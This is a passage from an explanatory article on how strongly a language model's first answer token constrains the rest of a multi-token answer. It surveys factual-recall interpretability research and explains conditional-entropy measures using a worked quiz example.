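# How Strongly the First Answer Token Determines the Rest of a Multi-Token Answer

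## How a model writes an answer of several tokens, and why studies often examine only the first

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It works with tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, rather than directly with letters or words. A common word is often a single token, while rarer words and names take several. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four, "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The right answer to "Who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*?" is "Adam Smith", which for most models is two tokens, " Adam" and " Smith" (the space belongs to the token). How strongly " Adam" determines " Smith" depends partly on English names and partly on what the model computes after it has written " Adam".

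At each step the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. With q for the question:

$$P(\text{Adam Smith} \mid q) = P(\text{Adam} \mid q) \times P(\text{Smith} \mid q, \text{Adam})$$

The simplest way to generate text from these probabilities is greedy decoding, which repeatedly runs the model and appends the most probable token to the text. The first token matters a lot because greedy decoding never revises an earlier choice. Suppose a model gives " David" 40% and " Adam" 35%. After " David", it gives " Hume" and " Ricardo" 50% each, so each of those full names has a probability of 20%. After " Adam", it gives " Smith" 95%, so "Adam Smith" has a probability of about 33% and is the most probable full name. Greedy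 decoding still writes " David", because a first token's probability is the total for all the answers that begin with it.

The first token a model writes may not be part of the answer. If a chat model replies "*The Wealth of Nations* was written by Adam Smith", the first answer token is " Adam", several tokens into the reply. Researchers usually deal with this by ending the prompt just before the answer or by including a few short examples in it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which studies cases where a model answers wrongly although a probe can read the correct answer from its layers, uses three such examples and includes a check that fully correct replies usually begin with an accepted answer token.

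### Where the second token gets its information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each position in the text so far. Each vector starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, which the model learned in training. A stack of layers then adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position i and layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some normalisation:

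$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here x is the state of the position, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. Each layer adds to the state rather than overwriting it, so researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer (the 48th in the GPT-2 version that Geva and colleagues studied), the model converts the state into logits for the next token.

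An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to only the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mix of what their states contain.

When a model predicts the second token of an answer, it can use information from the question only through attention to earlier positions. If a prompt ends in "Answer:" and the model answers " Adam Smith", it predicts " Adam" at the position of the colon and " Smith" at the next position, which " Adam" now occupies. The state at that position starts from the embedding of " Adam" (plus, in GPT-2, a vector for the position), not from the vector at the colon that produced " Adam". This embedding is the same whether the question was about economics or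 comedy films. Without attention to earlier positions, the layers above " Adam" would have no other information about the answer, and the model might give " Sandler" as high a probability as " Smith".

At each layer, attention at the " Adam" position can use the states that earlier positions reached one layer below, including those at the book's title and at the colon, where the model was forming its prediction of " Adam". Information that first appears at the colon in layer 40 is therefore available to the " Adam" position only from layer 41 onwards.

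The best-known account of how a model recalls a fact concerns the step before this one, the prediction at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues describe three stages. In the running example, MLPs in the early layers would first enrich the state at the subject's last token, "Nations", with information associated with the book. Information about the relation, authorship, would then reach the final position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers would use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. The evidence comes partly from attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the prediction by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The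 extraction stage appeared in about 70% of predictions, so the account is incomplete even for the models in the study.

Later work supports the outline of this account more than its details. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays, and found a circuit fairly consistent with the one Geva and colleagues described. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) also finds, across four architectures, that the relation takes effect in the middle layers and that the model commits to the particular subject late. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLPs are central in GPT-style models, while in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family, factual associations are located more in attention. It is therefore risky to assume that the three stages apply unchanged to a new model, and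 riskier to assume that they apply to later answer tokens, which this line of work did not examine.

### Scoring a fact by its first token

Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 queries per model for which the model predicted the correct next token. They call that token the attribute, even where it is only a prefix, such as "Wash" for "Washington". This practice of scoring or analysing a factual answer by its first token alone is the first-token convention. It is common in research on factual recall, though papers apply it differently.

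In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the full answer to select facts but measured the probability of only one token. To collect 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, they generated text greedily and kept the texts that named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then ran each prompt normally, again with noise added to the subject, and a third time with the noise still there but one internal state restored, to see how much of the correct prediction each restored state would bring back. They measured this by the probability of "the correct object token", in the singular, which averaged 27.0% on the clean prompts and 8.47% on the noisy ones. Measuring one token makes no difference for a single-token answer like "Seattle", but it would for a longer one like "Adam Smith".

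In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) also measure the model's behaviour on full answers but study its mechanism with vectors for single tokens. Their prompts state a false capital ("The capital of Poland is London") and then ask for the capital. To see which city the model would give, they had it write a full sentence and looked for "Warsaw" or "London" in it. To find the responsible attention heads, they compared how strongly each head pushes towards the output vector for each city. Each output vector belongs to one token, so a longer name on their list, such as "Akrotiri and Dhekelia", can be compared only through one of its tokens or some mixture of them.

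Their results are somewhat reassuring, since changing one head found in this way changed whole answers. In Pythia-1.4b, reversing the sign of a single head's contribution and scaling it down raised the share of answers with the false capital from 26% to 86.2%. But it also raised the share of outputs that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" from about 13% to more than 90%, a change in wording that a score taken only at the city's first token would have missed. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had started copying the prompt.

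In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) handled the problem by choosing facts whose first answer token mostly identifies the answer. Many of these answers were single tokens. They excluded answers whose first token is a single character and removed alternative answers that begin with "the". They also avoided prompts with two reasonable answers ("The Eiffel Tower is in" could continue with Paris or France) and answers with synonyms, such as football and soccer. This left 106 prompts across ten relations, mostly about topics such as sports, countries and cities.

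Even so, some ambiguity remained. For the prompt "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", Chughtai and colleagues list "California Institute of Technology" as the model's seventh-ranked continuation. A four-word name has no single rank, so this is presumably the rank of the token " California". After "university of", that token was surely more likely to complete "University of California".

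The reasons for examining only the first token are mostly practical. One run of the model gives one set of next-token scores, and the standard tools are built around it. Direct logit attribution, for instance, splits one token's score into the parts that each head and MLP added. A second answer token means a second prediction at a different position, with the first token now part of the input. Researchers must choose whether to supply the earlier tokens of the gold answer (the answer that the dataset counts as correct), which is called teacher forcing, or let the model continue from its own output. They must then work out how to combine results from two positions into one claim about where a fact is stored.

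Using only one-token answers avoids these problems but narrows the choice of facts. The Google DeepMind team did this with 1,500 athletes and three possible answers, " baseball", " basketball" and " football". In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (not the paper above with the same main title), Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that only about a tenth of the gold answers in three standard English question sets are a single token. They also found that in languages with non-Latin scripts the first token is usually a single character, the kind of case Chughtai and colleagues excluded as too vague.

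Recent studies still often examine only the first token. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers and tracks each answer through the layers by the logit of its first token. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that change over time and tests attention heads by their effect on the prediction of the correct next token. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) acknowledges that when two entities start with the same characters, it is not always possible to tell which one the model would have written, so the study mostly uses entities whose names start differently.

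### Three ways the rest could follow

Researchers who examine only the first token assume that the rest of the answer follows once that token is right. Sok and colleagues, who set out to test this assumption, describe the model as selecting an answer at the first token, then completing it under strong constraint from what it has already written. This justifies studying the first token alone only if that token points to one answer among those the model might give, and the model actually continues to that answer. If the aim is to explain how the model recalls the fact, the later tokens should also not need any recall of their own. This last condition can fail even when the model gets every answer right, because the model could produce " Smith" after " Adam" in at least three ways.

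One is string completion, in which the model produces the later tokens from the first token and common text patterns, without using the question. The clearest cases are words split into several tokens. Sok and colleagues give the example of "Leon", which "ardo" tends to follow regardless of the question. " Smith" could follow " Adam" in the same way, because the two words often appear together. The model would then also write " Smith" after " Adam" when asked who starred in *Happy Gilmore*, where the correct answer is Adam Sandler. If models generally complete answers this way, studies of the first token have covered all the factual recall.

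Another possibility is further recall, where the model retrieves more knowledge about the subject after writing the first token. At the position of " Adam", attention would return to "The Wealth of Nations" and extract the surname, perhaps by repeating something like the three stages that Geva and colleagues describe. A first-token study would then explain how the model retrieved "Adam" but not how it retrieved "Smith", which is arguably the more informative half of the name.

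Another possibility is early retrieval, in which the model retrieves the whole answer before it writes the first token, and the later steps only read it out. The state at the colon would already contain " Smith" alongside " Adam", and attention from the " Adam" position would read it from there. A first-token study would then examine the right place in the model but measure only part of what is there.

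The border between early retrieval and further recall is a little blurry. According to Geva and colleagues, the state at "Nations" holds many associations before the model writes anything, and " Smith" may well be one of them. But the answer is not retrieved until the model picks out the author from these associations. If it does so at the " Adam" position, by reading from the state at "Nations", that counts as further recall.

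One answer can also mix the three. For example, suppose a question asks who painted the *Mona Lisa*, and the first token of the answer "Leonardo da Vinci" is "Leon". The model hardly needs the question to write "ardo". After "Leonardo", though, both " da Vinci" and " DiCaprio" are plausible, so the model must either use the question again or have had the painter's full name available from the start.

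## Conditional entropy of the later tokens: definition, estimation and a worked example

A model could get from " Adam" to " Smith" by string completion, further recall or early retrieval. String completion is the only one in which the question has no influence once " Adam" is in place. Entropy can measure that influence, but it can't be used to distinguish further recall from early retrieval, because the rest of the answer depends on the question in both.

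The entropy of a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x) is, in bits,

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

An outcome that is certain has 0 bits of entropy, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty left about X once Y is known. It is the average of the entropy of X for each value of Y, weighted by how often that value occurs.

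Let F be the first answer token, R the rest of the answer up to and including its end, and Q the question. Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the uncertainty about the whole answer splits in two:

$$H(F,R \mid Q) = H(F \mid Q) + H(R \mid F,Q)$$

H(F|Q) is the uncertainty about the first token given the question, and H(R|F,Q) is the uncertainty about the remaining tokens once the first is also known. A low H(R|F,Q) means that the question and the first token together leave little uncertainty about the rest of the answer. This could be due entirely to the first token or mostly to the question, so a low value doesn't by itself establish string completion.

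To separate these cases one also needs H(R|F), which leaves out the question. This is the uncertainty of someone who knows only that the answer begins with " Adam" and has to guess how it goes on. The difference is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the question still contributes about the rest of the answer once the first token is known:

$$I(R;Q \mid F) = H(R \mid F) - H(R \mid F,Q)$$

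### Eight questions

Suppose a quiz has eight equally likely questions. One asks for the first name of the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, and another asks for the first name of the male lead in *Titanic*. The answer to both is "Leonardo", which the tokenizer splits into "Leon" and "ardo". Four other answers begin with "Adam": Adam Smith, Adam Driver, Adam Levine and Adam Lambert. The last two answers are "New York" and "New Delhi".

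" Adam" begins half of the answers, and "Leon" and " New" begin a quarter each, so H(F) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. After "Leon" the rest of the answer is certain (0 bits), after " Adam" there are four equally likely surnames (2 bits), and after " New" there are two equally likely cities (1 bit). H(R|F) is therefore 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 bits. None of the three first tokens has an uncertainty of 1.25 bits, so their individual values are worth reporting along with the average.

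Suppose several models receive the correct first token for each question. One always completes the answer correctly, so its H(R|F,Q) is 0 and the question supplies all 1.25 bits. Another ignores the question and always writes " Smith" after " Adam" and " York" after " New". Its H(R|F,Q) and H(R|F) are both 0, and it gets only half the answers right.

A third model gives the correct completion of "Leonardo" a probability of 1, the right surname 0.7, each of the other three surnames 0.1, and the right city 0.9. That leaves 1.36 bits for each Adam question and 0.47 for each city question, so H(R|F,Q) is 0.5 × 1.36 + 0.25 × 0.47, or about 0.80 bits. The question accounts for 0.45 of the 1.25 bits, yet every greedy continuation is correct. A fourth model's predictions don't depend on the question, and its probability is spread evenly over the surnames and over the cities.

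| Model | $H(R \mid F)$ | $H(R \mid F,Q)$ | $I(R;Q \mid F)$ | Correct greedy continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 8 of 8 |
| Right but unsure | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 8 of 8 |
| Always " Smith" and " York" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| Guesses evenly | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 4 of 8 |

(The even guesser gets four right whichever surname and city win the ties.)

All of this concerns only the model's output. The two Leonardo questions contribute nothing in any of the four models, but a real model might still look up the painter again before writing "ardo". Entropy would not reveal this second lookup, because the output would be the same.

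### How much the type of question explains

A model can use the question without knowing the fact. It might write " Smith" simply because the question is about economics, with no idea who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*. An intermediate baseline helps here. Let T be the relation the question asks about, or the type of answer it calls for. Since T depends only on the question, the question's contribution splits into a part that the type explains and a part that needs the particular question:

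$$I(R;Q \mid F) = \big[H(R \mid F) - H(R \mid F,T)\big] + \big[H(R \mid F,T) - H(R \mid F,Q)\big]$$

In the quiz, suppose the types are economist, actor, singer, city and so on. The type identifies Smith and Driver, but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty between the two singers and 1 bit between the two cities. H(R|F,T) is 0.5 bits, so for the model that always answers correctly, the type supplies 0.75 of the 1.25 bits and the other 0.5 require more specific information.

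The result depends heavily on how fine the types are. Sok and colleagues sort questions into seven broad answer types, such as person, location and date, to compare a correct first token with an incorrect one of the same type. With those labels, all four Adams are persons and both cities are locations, so the type would explain none of the 1.25 bits and the particular question would explain all of them. They also use finer subtypes, such as city and country for locations, but only as a check. Finer labels are safer here, because broad ones may credit the model with more specific knowledge than it has.

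### The limits of the question's contribution

Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, works out the limits of a closely related quantity, the information that a phrase before a query word and a phrase after it carry about each other. The paper contains no experiments. But Cukier points out that the same analysis applies if one fixes the opening phrase instead of the query, and that version has the form of I(R;Q|F). The limits become

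$$0 \le I(R;Q \mid F) \le \min\big[H(R \mid F),\, H(Q \mid F)\big]$$

Once the first token is known, the reduction in uncertainty about the later tokens from also knowing the question cannot exceed either the entropy of those later tokens or the entropy of the questions that lead to that first token.

Cukier distinguishes three extreme cases, all of which occur in the quiz. In the "arbiter" case, one item determines the other, as "peanut butter" and "and" lead to "jelly", and the information is at its maximum. The model that knows every answer is an example. In the "deterministic" case, the fixed item is enough by itself, as "carpe" is for "diem". Examples are "Leon" followed by "ardo" and all the output of the model that always writes " Smith" and " York". In the "independent" case, the continuation varies but doesn't depend on the other item, as when he, she or they "looked" up, down or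 sideways. The even guesser is an example.

The deterministic and independent cases both give zero information, but H(R|F) distinguishes them. If H(R|F) is zero, the first token determines the rest of the answer. If it is high, the rest remains uncertain given the first token, and the model isn't using the question to reduce that uncertainty.

Cukier also caps the information at the entropy of the vocabulary. This cap makes sense when each item is a single token, but the rest of an answer can be several tokens long, and its entropy can be higher than that of any single token.

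### What an entropy implies about the most probable continuation

Later sections rely on greedy continuation accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when the researcher supplies the gold first token and the model continues with its most probable token at each step. This accuracy is only loosely related to entropy.

Write p_max for the probability of the most probable continuation. Entropy is an average of log₂(1/p) over the continuations. No continuation is more probable than the top one, so every term in that average is at least log₂(1/p_max), and so is the average itself. Rearranged, this gives

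$$p_{\max} \ge 2^{-H}$$

If the entropy is 0.1 bits, the top continuation must have a probability of at least 93%. This minimum falls to 50% at 1 bit and 12.5% at 3 bits. The bound also holds for averages over questions. In the quiz, the unsure model's average entropy is 0.80 bits, so its average top probability must be at least 58%, and it is actually 82.5%.

The bound does not show whether the top continuation is correct. The model that always writes " Smith" has zero entropy but is wrong about Levine, Lambert and Driver. A model can also have high entropy and still answer correctly. If the right continuation has a probability of 10% and 900 wrong ones share the remaining 90% equally, the entropy is about 9.3 bits, but the greedy continuation is correct.

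Inferring accuracy from entropy requires a calibrated model. A model is calibrated if the continuations to which it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Its average top probability then equals its accuracy, so low entropy guarantees high accuracy. The unsure model in the quiz is far from calibrated, since it is right every time with an average top probability of 82.5%.

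When the rest of the answer has several tokens, greedy decoding can miss the most probable whole continuation, as it missed "Adam Smith" after choosing " David". The bound then applies to the next token if computed from next-token entropy, or to the most probable whole continuation if computed from the entropy of R, but not directly to the greedy output.

### Estimating the entropies of a real model

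If only one token remains, the entropy can be calculated exactly. One run of an open model on the question and the first token gives the probability of every possible next token, and the entropy is a sum over the vocabulary. With two tokens remaining, GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 allows 2.5 billion combinations. Most have negligible probability, so for short answers it is still feasible to follow only the more likely branches and track the probability left out.

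For longer answers, the usual method is sampling. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives the basic procedure as part of a theoretical argument about correcting a model's entropy. The procedure samples random continuations of a prefix from the model, sums log(1/p) over the tokens of each continuation, and averages the totals. With the question and the first token as the prefix, this average estimates H(R|F,Q) for one question.

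Such estimates are noisy. For an Adam question in the quiz, a single sample from the unsure model gives 0.51 bits if it is the right surname and 3.32 bits otherwise, while the true value is 1.36 bits. Averaging four samples still leaves a typical error of about 0.64 bits.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, reduce the noise with a method that statisticians call Rao-Blackwellization. The model still writes K random continuations, but at each step one records the exact entropy of the next-token distribution rather than the log-probability of the token that happened to come up. If T_j is the j-th answer token and t^(i) the i-th sampled continuation, the estimate is

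$$\hat{H}(R \mid f,q) = \sum_{j \ge 2} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} H\big(T_j \mid q, f, t^{(i)}_2, \ldots, t^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)$$

The only remaining randomness is in which earlier tokens the model generated. In the quiz, no tokens come between the first token and the one to predict, so a single sample gives an exact estimate. Ahmed and Singh used the method to look some steps ahead while choosing each token, and found that two to four samples were enough for very low variance. Most factual answers are much shorter than the text in that work, so the method should suit them well.

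Sok and colleagues record a quantity that takes less computation, the average entropy of the tokens in one greedy continuation. This average works as a measure of confidence for comparing two continuations, but it does not estimate H(R|F,Q), because it divides by the length and ignores every branch that greedy decoding does not take.

Entropy is also harder to estimate for commercial models. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) note in *Certain but not Probable?* that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and only along the sequence the model wrote. They put the missing probability into a single "other" token, which underestimates the entropy. Sok and colleagues instead spread the missing probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which overestimates the entropy because an even spread has the highest entropy possible.

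The true value lies between the two methods' estimates, which can be far apart. If the top 20 tokens cover 98% of the probability and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the missing 2% adds 0.11 bits under one method and about 0.42 under the other. When the second answer token is nearly certain, that difference may exceed the entropy from the top 20 tokens.

H(R|F) is harder to get from a model, because the model always sees some context. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one way to estimate it. The paper compares the average entropy of a model's predictions over a sample of contexts with the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is never smaller. If the sample is all questions whose answers begin with " Adam", the average entropy gives H(R|F,Q) for that first token, and the entropy of the averaged prediction gives H(R|F).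 For the unsure model, H(R|F,Q) is 1.36 bits. The four predictions average to 25% for each surname, so H(R|F) is 2 bits, and knowing the question reduces the uncertainty after " Adam" by 0.64 bits.

H(R|F,Q) also depends on which first tokens are averaged over. The chain rule holds for a model only if those tokens come from the model, including the wrong ones. If a researcher supplies gold first tokens instead, H(R|F,Q) describes only answers that have begun correctly. That value is more useful for judging the first-token convention, but adding it to the model's H(F|Q) does not give the entropy of the answer.

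### How much first-token entropy misses

Psycholinguists face the same problem with ordinary words. They use entropy to estimate how unsure a reader is about the next word, and for convenience they often calculate it from a language model's prediction of the word's first token. By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole word equals this first-token entropy plus the conditional entropy of the later tokens, so the first-token entropy never exceeds that of the whole word.

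Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, used GPT-2 small to measure the difference between first-token entropy and the entropy of the whole word. At each point in a text, they sampled 512 possible next words, including all of each word's tokens, and averaged log₂(1/p), where p is the word's probability. These estimates were higher than first-token entropy for all ten of the most frequent parts of speech in a collection of English stories. The relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for words such as prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives have several tokens. Because first-token entropy underestimates word entropy by an amount that varies, comparisons based on it can be misleading.

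The choice between first-token entropy and word entropy also changed how well entropy predicted reading times. Clark and colleagues added each version to a statistical model that already included word length, frequency and predictability. On the stories, which people read word by word at their own pace, first-token entropy improved the log-likelihood on held-out data by 29 and word entropy by 72. On eye-tracking data, the gains were tiny with both versions and mostly smaller with word entropy. With a variant of entropy that gives more weight to unlikely words, the whole-word version did better on seven of the eight measures.

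Factual answers consist largely of nouns and names, the group for which the gap was larger. The figures do not apply to them directly, because a quiz question narrows down the next word far more than a story usually does. A word-level measure would also stop at " Adam" in an answer such as "Adam Smith".

### What counts as one answer

Entropy treats different strings as different outcomes even if they mean the same thing. If the answer is the United States, a model might give " United" and " America" 50% each, which makes H(F|Q) 1 bit although all the probability is on one country. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes real errors of this kind, in which the right answer's probability is so spread over the first tokens of several names that none of them is the most likely first token.

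Fixing the first token removes much of this uncertainty, because only " States" fits after " United", but it does not remove all of it. After "Leonardo", a model may correctly stop or continue with " da Vinci". One remedy is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which Toney-Wails and Wails describe as entropy over meanings rather than token sequences. To estimate it, one samples full answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. Grouping can only lower the entropy, and a person or program must judge which answers are equivalent.

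When Sok and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B a single-token answer, the model sometimes failed to stop, turning "Colorado" into "Colorado River" and "Cow" into "Cowpox". Stopping is therefore part of the answer and should count in R. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), which applies Rao-Blackwellization to a different measure, treats the end marker as a state that the model cannot leave. Every step after it adds zero bits, so the same sum works for short and long answers. GPT-2 has no such marker for the end of a word and signals it only by starting the next token with a space. Clark and colleagues therefore used the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space as the probability that the word ends.

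H(R|F) also depends on where the gold answer ends. If the gold answers to the two Leonardo questions in the quiz were full names, the remainders would be "ardo da Vinci" and "ardo DiCaprio", and H(R|F) would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 bits.

The split between first token and rest also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that the total entropy of a text source is the same under any fixed tokenizer whose output can be converted back to the exact text. In the quiz the total is 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75 bits. A tokenizer with single tokens for "New York" and "New Delhi" would move a quarter of a bit from the rest to the first token, giving 1.75 + 1.0. A low H(R|F) may therefore just mean that the first tokens are long. The proof concerns the text itself, so two models trained with different tokenizers can still differ in total entropy.

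### The choice of questions

The value of H(R|F) for a given first token depends on which questions the quiz includes. If Adam Smith were the only Adam in the quiz, H(R|F) after " Adam" would be zero, and the question would seem to contribute nothing to the later tokens even if the model relied on it heavily.

Different gold answers in real datasets often share a first token. Sok and colleagues counted how many answers in the same dataset do so, excluding very short first tokens and one-token answers. In three English question sets, about 24% of the remaining questions had a first token that no other gold answer shared, and about 13% had one that more than 20 answers shared. They call this count a proxy, since a first token that is unique in a dataset can begin many answers outside it.

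Small samples also bias the estimate. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) discusses the long-known problem that entropy computed from observed counts is too low on average. If we draw two of the four Adam questions at random, with repeats allowed, the estimate is 0 bits when the draws match and 1 bit when they differ. It averages 0.75 bits, while the true value is 2. Most first tokens have only a few questions each, so this bias affects H(R|F) more than H(F) and makes answers look more like string completion than they are. Sampling more questions for a few chosen first tokens would reduce the bias more than adding many new first tokens.

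### Uncertainty in the model and in the world

A model's entropy measures the model's own uncertainty, which may have little to do with how uncertain the outcome really is. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, but GPT-4.1 answered "Heads" every time, with an entropy of about 0.0002 bits. Telling it that the coin was fair raised this only to 0.008 bits. With a factual question, the model's entropy is usually higher than the true entropy. There is one correct answer, so the true H(R|F,Q) is zero apart from differences in wording, and any entropy in the model is its own uncertainty.

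Cao and colleagues compare a model's entropy with its log loss, which is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigns to text written by people. They call a model calibrated if the two are equal. In models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found that entropy was close to log loss at the start of a generated text and rose above it as the text grew longer. This rise matters little for answers of a few tokens. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, lowered entropy and raised log loss. A chat model's low H(R|F,Q) may therefore partly reflect its tuning rather than its knowledge.

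Entropy and log loss can differ widely on the quiz. The unsure model has an entropy of 0.80 bits for the rest of the answer but a log loss of 0.30 bits on the gold answers, so it predicts them better than its entropy suggests. A model that always assigns 97% to " Smith" and 1% to each other surname after " Adam" has an entropy of 0.24 bits on the four " Adam" questions but a log loss of about 5 bits.

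## How uncertainty is spread over the tokens of real answers

The entropies in the quiz came from invented probabilities. Sok and colleagues measured entropy in real answers by having Llama-3.1 8B answer TriviaQA, a large set of English trivia questions, using greedy decoding and with no documents provided. They recorded the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at each position of the answer. Entropy was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply after that.

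They also tested how well the entropy at each position predicts whether the answer is correct. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A predictor no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. First-token entropy did nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while the entropies of the second and third tokens did much worse.

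The first of these results is less surprising than it looks, because the whole-answer average includes the first token. If the three tokens of an answer have entropies of 2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, the first token contributes 91% of the total. The second token's entropy depends on which answer the model has begun. After " David", it measures the model's uncertainty about whether " Hume" comes next, which has little to do with whether the model could have finished "Adam".

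The first token has predictive value in other models too. Across 16 models and three English question sets, Sok and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.63 (Gemma-3 270M) and 0.83 (Llama-3.1 70B). Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, got an average of 0.82 from three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A method that takes much more computation, sampling ten more answers and counting how many mean the same as the greedy one, averaged 0.79. Gabriel and Wang also give a rough idea of how much the later words add. The average AUROC was 0.75 when they counted only how many samples shared the greedy answer's first word, and 0.79 when the whole answer had to match.

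All these figures compare answers to different questions, so a high AUROC may only mean that entropy separates easy questions from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions that a model answers ten times each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten have a certainty score of 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. In the paper's tests on mathematics and science problems, all five models' certainty scores were better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. First-token entropy may likewise show that a model tends to get a question right without showing that " Adam" is a better start than " David".

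### Why entropy falls along almost any string

Sok and colleagues point out that the drop after the first token is to be expected, since the start of an answer constrains the rest. In terms of entropy, knowing the first token T₁ cannot raise the average uncertainty about the second token T₂:

$$H(T_2 \mid T_1, Q) \le H(T_2 \mid Q)$$

This compares one token with and without some context, so it does not guarantee that the second token has lower entropy than the first. If every answer began with "The", the first token would have zero entropy and all the uncertainty would be in the second. But if two positions would be about equally uncertain on their own, the later one will usually have lower entropy because the model is conditioned on more of the string.

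Linguists had the same problem with the sounds and letters of words. Several studies had found that later segments are easier to predict than earlier ones, and took this as a sign that languages put more information at the beginnings of words. *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions* (Pimentel, Cotterell and Roark, 2021) challenges that inference with an invented language in which the second half of every word repeats the first, as in "foofoo" and "barbar". Either half identifies the word equally well, but the half read second has almost no entropy, whether the word is read from left to right or from right to left.

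The quiz behaves similarly. The surname identifies the answer completely, while " Adam" leaves four possibilities, but the left-to-right figures make the first token seem to matter more. From left to right, the first token has 1.5 bits of entropy and the rest of the answer has 1.25. From right to left, the remainder has 2.75 bits, because "ardo" occurs twice and the six other remainders once each, and the first token has 0 bits, because the remainder determines it. The total is 2.75 bits in both directions.

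Pimentel and colleagues tested the effect on word lists from 151 languages, using small models trained to predict each segment. When the models read from left to right, segments in the first half of a word were significantly harder to predict in all but one language. The pattern mostly disappeared or reversed when the models read from right to left. In 39 of the 41 lists taken from Wikipedia, for example, the second half was then significantly harder.

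They then tried three controls that give every position the same amount of context:

- no context at all
- only the position and the length of the word
- all the other segments of the word.

The gap between the two halves shrank from 31% to between 4% and 14%, depending on the control. Words in many languages seem to carry somewhat more information at the start, but most of the original gap had other causes. One was the end-of-word marker, which is easy to predict and always comes last. Leaving it out alone reduced the left-to-right gap from 31% to 22%.

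Sok and colleagues did not apply any such control to answer tokens. The third would be the most informative, because it would compare the uncertainty about the first token given the rest with the uncertainty about the rest given the first token. Although a model such as Llama only reads from left to right, we can compute the probabilities it gives to " Adam Smith", " David Smith" and so on, and use them to work out how uncertain the first token is once " Smith" is fixed. In the quiz, the uncertainty is 0 bits for the first token given the rest and 1.25 bits for the rest given the first token.

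The same drop in uncertainty occurs outside factual answers. Zhou and colleagues examined words of two, three and four tokens in text that five models wrote while solving mathematics and science problems. In every model, uncertainty was lower at the later tokens of a word than at the first. They suggest that the first token helps to select the word and the later ones complete its spelling or grammatical form. The drop that Sok and colleagues found may therefore come largely from how words are split into tokens, so it is weak evidence that the model has retrieved the whole answer by the time it writes the first token.

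Zhou and colleagues compared only words with the same number of tokens, which is worth copying. Only answers with at least three tokens have a third token, so averaging by position without accounting for length compares different sets of answers. This matters for words because Pimentel and colleagues found that segments of longer words are easier to predict on average, even when they looked only at the first two segments.

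### The first token of a false statement

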